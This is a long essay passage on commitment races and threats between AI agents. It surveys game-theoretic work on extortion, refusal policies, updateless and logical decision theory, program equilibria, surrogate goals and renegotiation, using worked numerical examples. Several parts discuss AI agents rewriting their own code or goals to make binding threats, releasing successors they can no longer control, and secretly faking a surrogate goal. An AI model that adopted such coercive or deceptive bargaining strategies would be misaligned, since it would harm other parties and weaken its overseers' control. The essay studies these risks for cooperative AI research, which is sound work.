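In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) restates the elimination argument. For example, suppose the surplus is 100, the uncommitted split is 50–50, k = 1 and, at first, attempts never fail. An agent gains nothing by paying to commit to 50 or less, because staying flexible gets it at least as much without the cost. Both agents know this, so each knows that the other will only commit to more than 50.

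An agent that commits to 70 gets a net 69 against a flexible rival, but it always clashes with a committed rival and loses 1. It would do better to commit to the whole 100 with a probability of 70% and otherwise stay flexible. This mixture averages 84.3 against a flexible rival. Against a rival committed to 80, it averages 5.3, because the agent is sometimes free to accept the remaining 20. The same reasoning eliminates every demand below 100, so the only strategies left are to stay flexible and to demand everything.

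If attempts never fail, the remaining choice resembles the game of Chicken. One agent may demand everything while the other stays flexible, or both may randomise. With these numbers, agents that randomise each demand everything 98% of the time, so they clash in about 96% of cases and each expects to gain only 1.

A small chance of failure removes the reason to stay flexible. If Bob is sure to try to commit to demanding everything, but his attempt may fail, Alice wants to be committed when it does, because she then gets 100 instead of 50. If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.9, both agents try to commit to demanding everything and clash 81% of the time. Each expects 8.5 after costs, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

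The effect of a fall in k is stark in this example:

| Cost of an attempt, k | What the agents do when q = 0.9 | How often they clash |
|---|---|---|
| Above 45 | Neither tries to commit | Never |
| Between 4.5 and 45 | One demands everything and the other stays flexible | Never |
| Below 4.5 | Both demand everything | 81% |

(In the middle range the agents may also randomise, and then they sometimes clash.) The result supports the race argument better than anything in Kokotajlo's essay does, because it follows from stated assumptions and doesn't require the agents to be mistaken about each other. An even split, which was stable in the illustration above, isn't stable here, because an agent content with half has no reason to pay for a commitment to half.

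The surplus in these models is the gain from a deal. An executed threat leaves its target worse off than before the two agents met, so agents that clash over threats could lose more than the models imply.

### What the result depends on

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lists the conditions behind the 2008 result: commitments are irreversible, cost little, and may fail; agents can attempt them only before negotiations; and neither agent sees the other's attempt before choosing its own.

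That last condition matters a lot for AI agents that might read each other's code. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) reviews work by Li (2011) and by Chung and Wood (2019) on what happens when one agent sees the other's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The first agent then lowers its demand to leave the second enough that it won't risk a commitment. They avoid conflict even if the second agent can't tell whether the first's attempt succeeded, but the second must see exactly how much the first demanded. Miettinen argues that noise in this observation can bring the severe conflict back.

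With the same numbers as before, avoiding conflict doesn't make the deal fair. When q = 0.9, Alice needs to leave Bob only about 4 units to keep him from trying to commit, and she expects about 90 while he expects about 9. When q = 0.5, she must leave him 46, and they expect 51 and 48. The advantage of going first is therefore large when commitments are reliable and very small when they often fail. Letting agents see each other's commitments in time prevents the clash, but whoever commits first still gains a large advantage, so agents have a reason to race to commit.

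The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random while bargaining continues. The agents start with incompatible demands and hold out until one loses its commitment, then agree. They lose time but not the whole surplus, and the terms are more equal when commitments decay quickly. In Miettinen and Perea's model, commitments last for a single round and the agents take turns making offers. They agree at once, and the agent that receives the first offer has a modest advantage. These models may describe an AI that can undo changes to its own code better than the 2008 model does. An AI that has released a fixed successor it can no longer control is closer to the irreversible case.

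Unreliable commitments do less harm. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium outcome approaches a generalised Nash bargaining solution, which allows for differences in bargaining power. This fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's formula, in which commitment attempts that succeed 10% of the time lead to conflict only 1% of the time.

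The agents may also meet again. In Pei's model, they divide a new surplus in every period, and each division sets the precedent for the next. An agent that gives way today starts from a worse position tomorrow, so it has a reason to resist. Pei shows that when agents are patient and commitment is cheap, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the surplus in almost every period. He doesn't show that agents would reach one of these equilibria, but the result undercuts the general claim that cheap commitment must lead to extreme demands. It also suggests that the race is most dangerous between agents that expect to deal with each other only once.

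With more than two parties, the voting rule affects whether bargaining is efficient. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiators who declare a minimum share they will accept. If every party must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. If a majority is enough, even a large one, every equilibrium is efficient. Miettinen explains that the others can leave the most stubborn party out of the deal, so stubbornness is no longer an advantage. When only two agents are bargaining, neither can be left out, because each has a veto.

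The evidence about how people behave is thin. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which a person about to receive an offer could first commit to reject low ones. People used this power to get more, but less aggressively than the theory predicts. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Miettinen points to Kiefer (1988), who found that American labour disputes were about as likely to end at one stage as at another, as one would expect if commitments decay at random. However, research on British health insurance claims found that settlement became more likely over time, which fits other explanations of delay. AI agents might also care less about fairness than people do.

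### Agents that commit to everything at once

Some decision theorists hope that better reasoning would let AI agents avoid the race. They propose an "updateless" agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if another action looks better now. In the usual example, a traveller is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. An agent that reconsiders its options in town would see no reason to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. An updateless agent would pay, because paying was part of the best policy, so it gets the lift.

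An updateless agent can make credible threats without a separate commitment device, because it will carry out a threat if doing so was part of its best policy. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", and he thinks consequentialist agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. But no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. It has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents' programs will do, before it fixes the beliefs it will use to judge its policies. The race is then over how soon to stop thinking and fix those beliefs. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and says he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to it.

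Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents can still get caught in commitment races. An updateless agent does whatever looks best according to its initial beliefs. Judged by those beliefs, learning about other agents can seem harmful, because an agent that adjusts to what it learns gives up bargaining power. Soto sees an unavoidable trade-off between keeping that power and responding well to what others do.

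For example, suppose an updateless agent starts out believing that everyone would accept an even split of 100, and that 70% of rivals would read its policy and give way to a fixed demand for 80, while the other 30% would never give way. By its estimate, demanding 80 gets it 56 on average, compared with 50 from an even split. It doesn't add "but I'll take 20 if you lock in 80 first", because the rivals who read its policy would then lock in 80. When it meets a rival that has reasoned in the same way, both insist on 80 and get nothing. Because both agents are updateless, they would make the same choice again, since it was the best policy given their priors.

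One critic replied that the race results from bad design. A well-designed agent, he argued, should never be worse off for learning something true. In Chicken, it would first propose a fair lottery over who swerves. If it learned that the other driver had already committed to going straight, it would still go straight often enough that the other driver would have done better on average by accepting the lottery. Other agents would foresee this and gain by cooperating. On this view, agents should choose a decision procedure partly for its effect on the procedures others choose.

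Soto answered that this works only against agents with suitable beliefs. The other driver may have a different notion of a fair lottery, or may have committed to punish anyone whose notion differs from its own. He thinks an agent can guarantee that information never hurts it only by being completely updateless, which he considers unwise in a world far more complicated than any prior can capture. He concedes that agents with favourable priors could coordinate, and that many subjects may in practice be safe to think about. Soto says Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to avoid these traps, but he is less confident himself.

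Soto seems to be right that updatelessness alone guarantees nothing, since the example above needs only a mistaken prior. But the example doesn't show that clashes would be common. How common they would be depends on the beliefs advanced AI systems start with and how early they stop revising them, and neither side has offered evidence about these.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo was more hopeful than his original essay might suggest. He expects advanced AIs to handle commitment races better than people do, although he still worries about them. He suggested that an agent could keep reasoning about most things while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. He also doubts that many real agents start out as pure consequentialists, and rivals with some built-in resistance to exploitation would make bullying a poor gamble. But he thinks the incentive to move first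 applies to protective commitments too, so an agent that wants to be hard to exploit has a reason to bind itself before it learns what a threatener has done.

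## The case that targets can commit not to give in

A target can use the same commitment devices as a threatener. Suppose Bob rewrites his code to refuse Alice's demand whatever the consequences, and she reads the code before she wires the button. Threatening him would gain her nothing and could cost her $500, so she leaves him alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument in 1984 about self-interested people who can't deceive one another. Any of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out every threat even when doing so leaves him worse off. Parfit's answer was to become a "threat-ignorer", because a threat-fulfiller who can see that you will ignore a threat has no reason to make it.

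Cheap commitment may even help Bob more than Alice. A forfeit of just over $500 is enough to bind her. Bob would need a forfeit of more than $9,000 to stop himself paying, because paying saves him $9,000 once the button is live. People can seldom bind themselves against a temptation that large. They can make giving in somewhat harder by announcing that they never will. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the American policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. An agent that can edit its own code might overcome a temptation of $9,000 as easily as one of $500.

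### A decision theory that refuses threats

Some decision theorists, most famously the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a well-designed agent wouldn't need to bind itself, because sound reasoning would already lead it to refuse. Yudkowsky rejects causal decision theory, the standard account in academic philosophy, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best physical consequences. If Bob follows that theory, he will pay once Alice has wired the button.

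Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes the alternative that Yudkowsky favours. A logical decision theorist asks which answer from their own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting its effects wherever somebody works it out, including in Alice's planning before she wires anything. Alice can predict the answer Bob's procedure leads to, so she will wire the button if it is "pay" and won't bother if it is "refuse". Bob therefore does best with a procedure that leads to "refuse". The updateless traveller who pays the driver on reaching town reasons in a similar way. An agent of this kind with published code would refuse blackmail because of how it evaluates decisions in general, so its designers wouldn't need to add a special rule.

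Parfit doubted this last step. In his example, two people share an island, and one is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb. The threat-fulfiller forgets that the other has become a threat-ignorer and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but was still irrational to refuse in that moment, since refusing was disastrous for the person refusing and better for no one. A logical decision theorist would answer that others can exploit a procedure that makes an exception for such moments. Deterrence doesn't depend on who is right about the word "rational", as long as the agent really will refuse.

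The theory also does not always favour targets. According to Arbital, a logical agent responding in a $10 Ultimatum Game will refuse any offer below $9 if the proposer is a causal agent that knows it faces a logical agent. The proposer then does best to offer $9. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the logical agent can announce that it will cooperate in only two rounds out of three, and will defect forever if the other player ever defects. The causal agent goes along with this because it gets 4 points every three rounds by doing so and 3 by resisting. The logical agent gets 7. Its announcement is a threat in the sense used here, because defecting forever would hurt both players. The same reasoning that leads an agent to refuse threats can therefore lead it to threaten anyone it expects to give in.

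### Refusing by degrees

Flat refusal works badly when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that in a one-shot game, a logical responder deciding what to accept can take into account that the proposer may have predicted its reply. It could refuse everything below $5, and a proposer that knew this would offer $5. But if the proposer sincerely thought $4.99 was fair and offered that, both would get nothing.

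Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, sets out a more lenient policy that Yudkowsky had described in a work of fiction. The responder accepts an unfair offer often enough to save much of the value, but not so often that greed pays. If the proposer keeps $6 where $5 is fair, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 it would have got from an even split. The same holds for any larger share x if the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. Arbital gives the formula

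p = (5/x)^1.01,

where the exponent makes the proposer's average fall a little as its demand rises.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Yudkowsky doesn't intend the rejections as punishment, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. This leniency makes the incentive to offer a fair split very weak. Compared with a fair split, a proposer that tries to keep $9 loses 3 cents on average, while the responder loses $4.45. If the proposer overestimates the chance of acceptance by even one percentage point, the greedy offer looks better than the fair one. *Probabilistic Negotiation* therefore advises responders to publish their acceptance curve and let the other side follow its own incentives.

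Repeated offers cause another problem. One of Samin's readers pointed out that if the responder judges each offer separately, a proposer can start with an outrageous one and improve it slightly after each rejection. Even if the responder refuses any further unfair offers after the first rejection, a proposer that asks for $9, succeeds half the time and otherwise settles for an even split would average $7. Samin suggests rejecting every first offer from such a proposer, explaining the policy, and giving it one last chance. The reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer after learning something new, and a responder often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic.

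Samin extends the policy to Chicken. In his version, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gains 2 on average. When the other driver has committed to going straight, Samin's agent swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. Refusing outright to swerve would cause a crash every time, instead of 3% of the time.

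Samin concludes that in many games an agent can usually give in and still leave threateners with nothing to gain. This works in Chicken because the committed driver loses twenty times as much in a crash as it stands to win. A target must refuse much more often when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. Alice, for example, gains $1,000 if Bob gives in (d) and loses $500 if she has to carry out her threat (c). If committing costs her k, she profits on average when Bob gives in with a probability above (c + k)/(d + c), which is one third when commitment is free. Bob must therefore refuse at least two-thirds of the time, and he loses $10,000 each time he refuses a threat she has committed to.

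Bob also has to know Alice's costs. Samin advises a target to refuse if it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A target that knows a little can be misled, because threateners have a reason to exaggerate what carrying out the threat would cost them. If Bob wrongly believed that pressing the button cost Alice $2,500, he might give in up to 71% of the time, and she would gain about $570 per threat.

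### How many refusers it takes

The same threshold applies to a population of targets that Alice can't tell apart. Threatening them stops paying once more than two-thirds always refuse if commitment is free, or more than 40% if k = $400. A given share of refusers therefore protects the population less as k falls. If commitment is free and Alice binds herself to a lottery, so that her button fires after only 15% of refusals, more than 93% of targets must refuse before her threats stop paying.

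If refusers are too few to stop the threats, refusing adds to the harm. The table assumes that commitment is free and that Alice threatens everyone whenever she would gain from it on average.

| Targets who refuse | Does Alice threaten them? | Average loss per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $1,000 |
| 30% | Yes | $3,700 |
| 60% | Yes | $6,400 |
| 70% | No | $0 |

This gives each target a reason to let the others do the refusing. A lone refuser loses $10,000 instead of $1,000, while everyone shares any deterrence that results. Baumann therefore describes measures against extortion as a public good. He expects the average agent to benefit from them, at least while it doesn't know whether it will be a threatener or a target. But he isn't sure the benefit would justify the effort for any single agent. If Alice can read each target's code, she can leave refusers alone and threaten those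 who will pay, so a refuser's protection no longer depends on what the others do.

Counterthreats reduce the share of refusing targets needed to deter threats. If Bob is certain to respond by pressing the button he has in Baumann's example, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500. If commitment is free, she then needs more than 71% of targets to give in, up from 33%, so she is deterred if 29% refuse.

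Bob has to commit to his counterthreat too, because once Alice has pressed her button, pressing his own costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and an agent that can rewrite its code might be able to commit to either. But if deterrence fails, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. Other agents may also be unable to tell whether he is preparing to retaliate or to make threats of his own.

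A target could also punish the threat itself, even if the threatener backs down. Suppose every target reliably imposed a $400 loss on anyone who threatened it. Alice would then need more than 60% of targets to give in even if commitment were free, the same share as when commitment cost $400. If the loss were $1,000, she wouldn't profit even if every target gave in. Targets could therefore restore the cost that cheap commitment had removed, provided they were able to punish the threatener.

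Human societies rely heavily on third parties to deter threats. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem where governments suppress it. Baumann suspects that legal prosecution is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. A population in which nearly everyone gives in can still be safe if carrying out a threat harms the threatener enough. AI agents without a common authority would have to impose that harm themselves.

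### Threateners that have already committed

Refusing a threat deters the threatener only if it expected refusal when it committed to the threat. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that defenders of refusal too readily assume the threatener will expect it. Under their proposal, which DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy works if the other side chooses its best response to it. But an agent that follows the Fair Policy doesn't choose its own best response to the other side's commitments, because doing so would leave it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why the other side shouldn't reason the same way.

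For example, suppose Alice expects 60% of targets to give in. With free commitment, she expects to gain $400 per threat, so she binds herself without checking what any particular target will do. If she were known to check first, every target would have a reason to commit to refusing. She then meets Bob, who has bound himself to refuse, and she loses $500 while he loses $10,000. She regrets the commitment, but it was a reasonable gamble given what she believed. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made the same point on Samin's post, saying that both sides have an incentive to adopt a strategy that doesn't depend on the other's.

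How much this weakens the case for refusal depends on how many threateners commit without checking. Suppose each would-be threatener that Bob meets either has already bound itself or reads his policy first and threatens him only if that pays. If he always gives in, each of them takes $1,000 from him. If he always refuses, those that check leave him alone, but each one that is already bound costs him $10,000. Refusing is then the better policy only if fewer than one in ten are already bound. That figure is d/h, the size of the demand divided by the harm. A more lenient policy can tolerate more of them:

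| Bob's policy | Average loss to a threatener already bound | Beats always paying if the share already bound is below |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | $10,000 | 10% |
| Give in just under a third of the time | $7,000 | 14% |
| Hold a counterthreat and give in just under 71% of the time | $3,860 | 26% |

The figures assume that committing uses no resources and that a counterthreat always works. They suggest that flat refusal is a poor choice when the harm is very large, the demand is small and many threateners commit without checking.

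Samin says that the timing of a commitment shouldn't affect how a target responds to it. A target that gave in more readily to threateners that had committed early would encourage early commitment. If it responds to all threateners in the same way, committing early loses on average, and agents that understand this won't do it. Yudkowsky has said that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a rival that seems committed. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to play in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outmanoeuvre them.

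Another defender, replying to DiGiovanni, suggested that agents might learn from experience, or work out in advance, that most others will accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni answered that some agents might just as well have committed to high demands, which would make it risky to insist on fairness. He also doubted that all capable agents will converge on the same way of bargaining. Agents may have to make high-stakes decisions before they are very capable, and those that accept the same decision theory can still model the situation differently. The most effective way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently.

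The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept fair ones. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to how confidently others predict this. He is right that refusal gives no protection against a threatener that is already bound, and Samin is right that a threatener with accurate beliefs wouldn't bind itself against a population of refusers. They still disagree about what threateners will believe before they have met any targets. If that is the main disagreement, a refusal policy does the most good when targets adopt it early and make it widely known.

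### Which demands count as threats

An agent that refuses to give in to threats also has to decide which demands count as threats. One of Samin's readers warned that anyone who ignores every threat will soon ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Samin agreed that this isn't a threat in his sense, because repossessing the house serves the lender's own interests whether or not the prospect of repossession makes anyone pay. Likewise, a landlord evicts a tenant to find one who will pay the rent. An agent should give way in such cases, just as it should avoid a boulder rolling down a hill.

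A threatener might therefore try to resemble a boulder, or send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that the target should look at why the obstacle is there, and treat it as a threat if somebody put it there to make the target give way.

This test is hard to apply to an agent that can rewrite its goals. Suppose Alice has given herself a penalty for backing down, as Miller and colleagues imagine, so that she now prefers pressing the button to leaving it alone. Judged by her present goals, she is only doing what she wants, like the lender. But she adopted those goals to extract money from Bob, so by Samin's test he should refuse. To apply the test, Bob needs to know how she came to have her goals, and he may not be able to learn that from her current code.

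People also disagree about harm that benefits the person who inflicts it. One reader of Yudkowsky's fiction took him to mean that farmers should give half their wheat to robbers who could otherwise profit by killing them, since in killing them the robbers would only be pursuing their own interests. Another objected that this exception greatly weakens the rule against giving in. It also gives an extortionist a reason to arrange to profit from the harm, for instance by betting on it. Punishment for crime is also disputed. Samin thinks punishments that exist only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents, while a critic replied that a state gains by carrying them out, because other people are watching.

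Refusal can itself look like a threat. If a proposer offers $4 out of $10, a purely self-interested responder would accept. A responder that refuses in order to get $5 leaves the proposer worse off than a self-interested one would, so it is practising extortion under Baumann's tentative definition. Most people would say it is standing up for a fair share, but that judgment relies on a standard of fairness that the definition doesn't contain.

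### The missing general rule

Refusal policies work well in small games with known payoffs, but Kokotajlo doubts that any simple decision theory will do well among many different agents that learn about one another, modify themselves and make commitments over a long period. He suspects that most people might handle such a setting better than the best simple rule, though he hopes he is wrong. He suggests, among other things, giving an ordinary utility-maximising agent a classifier that recognises when someone is exploiting the agent and prevents it from giving in. The agent's safety would then depend on the classifier, and an adversary able to simulate the agent could search for demands that the classifier misses.

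Defenders concede part of this. According to Arbital, nobody has proved a unique solution to the Ultimatum Game for logical agents, and it may be impossible to derive a standard of fairness from first principles. In the discussion Kokotajlo took part in, Yudkowsky said he had been describing properties a solution ought to have and had no way to derive one. He acknowledged a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve.

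Better prediction wouldn't necessarily resolve it either. Baumann considers two agents with visible source code that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener may foresee a refusal and leave the target alone. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in. Something other than prediction therefore has to determine which outcome occurs.

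## The case that conditional commitments limit the damage

Alice could rewrite her code to bind herself to peace as easily as to a threat. Her promise could also depend on Bob's code, so that it holds only if he has made a matching promise. Supporters argue that such conditional commitments can make cooperation stable. Agents could also commit in advance to a less destructive kind of conflict in case they still fail to agree.

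### Programs that read each other

The idea comes from open-source games, in which the players are programs that can read one another's code before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the example of two programmers each deciding whether to share disk space. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, the sharer gets 0 and the other gets 4. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if Alice binds herself to share, Bob does better by keeping his space to himself.

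Tennenholtz's solution is a program that shares if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise doesn't. If both programmers submit it, both programs share. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program won't share, so he gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither programmer can gain by switching, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium".

Tennenholtz extends the result to other games and to any number of players. Each player submits a program that follows an agreed plan as long as all the programs match. If one differs, the others hold its owner to the lowest payoff they can force. The commitment to follow the plan therefore includes a threat, although in equilibrium nobody has to carry it out.

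Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. It describes programs that look for a proof that the other side will cooperate, so they don't need identical code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that simulate each other. Such a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the other does. The other may simulate it in turn, but the chain ends once one of them cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average. With three players, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end.

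Conditional commitments may also become available later than simple threats. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says they are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents would have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. If so, k, the cost of commitment, could for a time be low for threats but still high for conditional promises.

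### Too many possible agreements

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) showed how much conditional commitments could achieve in any two-player game. In their model, either player can play the original game without committing. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Neither spouse can do better than hiring a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does, and if both hire one, they settle peacefully.

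The devices have to respond to each other's instructions, because responding to each other's final actions can lead to contradictions. For example, if two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, they cannot both keep their promises.

Under the theorem, suitable devices can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two players who can each fight or give up. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Players who randomise independently can't both average more than about 3.1, but devices that share a coin toss can give each an average of 5. However, a lottery that gives Alice 8 on average and Bob 2 is also an equilibrium, because Bob could secure only 2 by fighting.

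The theorem is no more reassuring about Alice's button. The worst she can do to Bob is leave him with nothing, so he might pay nothing, pay $1,000 or hand over nearly all of his $10,000 in response to a threat she never carries out. Any of these could be an equilibrium.

Agents that can read each other's code may also fail to settle on the same equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing. Each assistant thinks the other has probably submitted a program that holds out for its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on a different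 one. Each therefore submits a program that always insists on its own favourite, so they choose different slots and the meeting doesn't happen.

Private information can cause further failures. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that let agents conditionally reveal what they know, and proves another folk theorem for that setting. Like the original theorem, it shows that efficient agreements are possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents will find the same one.

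### Surrogate goals

Agents that can't count on reaching an agreement can still make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would keep the same prospects and avoid the fighting.

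Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the researcher Caspar Oesterheld with proposing them in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann with naming them in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose Bob hands his decisions to an AI agent. He gives it the added goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money, with exactly the same weight as preventing her from destroying his $10,000. Alice can now demand $1,000 and threaten to burn $500 if she doesn't get it. Burning the money costs her as much as pressing the button, and the agent is just as likely to pay, so her bargaining power is unchanged.

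| What happens | If she threatens to press the button | If she threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent pays | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $9,500, Bob $10,000 |

If the agent refuses 30% of the time, Bob's average loss falls from $3,700 to $700. A surrogate goal removes the harm to targets from executed threats, but it does nothing to stop extortion, because Bob still pays Alice just as often.

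So far Alice has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making Bob's agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Each percentage point of reduced willingness would cost Alice $15 per threat on average, so even a small reduction should persuade her to threaten to burn money instead. But if she overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens to press the button anyway, Bob's agent is more likely to refuse, and he may lose everything.

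Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal doesn't harm Alice, whereas a policy of refusing all threats does. Bob could instead offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone, but he would need to judge how she would otherwise treat his agent to set the amount. With a surrogate goal, he doesn't need to work out how strong her bargaining position is or whether she is likely to threaten him.

### Renegotiation

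DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a more general remedy for open-source games. Each agent submits a renegotiation program, which contains a default program and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

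In the scheduling example, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever they would otherwise choose different slots.

The agents still have to settle on an improvement, which could be as hard as agreeing in the first place. To make this easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program offers. If the sets overlap, the programs choose one from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each agent will be willing to offer enough to guarantee both of them a minimum payoff. Each agent's minimum is the least it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. This is roughly what the agent would get if it fully conceded.

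Suppose the only efficient outcomes are that Bob pays Alice $1,000 or pays nothing. Alice has committed to pressing the button unless he pays, Bob has committed to refusing, and both have renegotiation programs. The bound guarantees Alice $10,000 and Bob $9,000. They could reach it by having Bob destroy $1,000 of his own money while Alice leaves the button alone. This saves him $9,000 and her $500. Alice gets no more than she would by dropping the threat, so she has no reason to reject another settlement to get this one.

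How much the bound protects Bob depends on which outcomes are possible. If he could also hand over all $10,000, a full concession would leave him with nothing, so the bound would guarantee him no more than he would have if she pressed the button.

The result assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly and recognise renegotiation programs. Each agent must also be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for offering the extra outcomes that secure the minimum. If an agent expects to do equally well whether or not it offers more outcomes, it must prefer to offer them. The agents don't need accurate beliefs about what programs they will meet, which makes the result more useful for agents that have never dealt with one another. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can't always expect to do better than the minimum.

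### How softer conflict could backfire

Making conflict less damaging may encourage agents to risk it. In the renegotiation example, a refusal costs Alice nothing instead of $500. If commitment is also free, she gains on average by threatening anyone who might pay. When a refusal cost her $500, she needed a better than one-in-three chance of success. Bob would never lose more than $1,000 to any one threat, but he might face far more threats.

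Bob could agree to renegotiate only if Alice demands no more than she would from an agent that didn't renegotiate. Her code might show that she makes the same demand of both kinds of agent. But she might have chosen to make a high demand of everyone because she expected most agents to renegotiate, and her code wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

A surrogate goal doesn't change Alice's incentives, since she still loses $500 when she carries out a threat. However, it gives Bob a reason to cheat. Once a carried-out threat no longer hurts him, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice suspects that his agent secretly doesn't care about burned money, she will threaten to press the button instead. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that the goal works only if it is credible, so Bob has to go to the trouble of proving it is real, much as Alice does with a threat.

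Earlier commitments could also rule these remedies out. If Alice has already bound herself to press the button, she can't switch to burning money when Bob's agent adopts a surrogate goal. Two AIs that have each locked in a demand for 60% of a resource can't renegotiate. Bob might even prevent his agent from adopting a surrogate goal by forbidding it ever to change its goals. Agents therefore need to adopt these remedies before making other commitments, but a commitment race pushes them to make those commitments quickly.

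### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require agents to see how other agents make decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what each side did. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such commitments. A surrogate goal seems to need much more transparency, because the other side has to see how the agent makes its decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that level of transparency is probably unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome decide in their own heads.

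The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, and chooses whether to send its navy or just announce its claim. They can improve on this with a "token game", in which each country privately writes down "navy" or "announce" and both reveal their choices at the same time. They then do what they agreed in advance for that combination.

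| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

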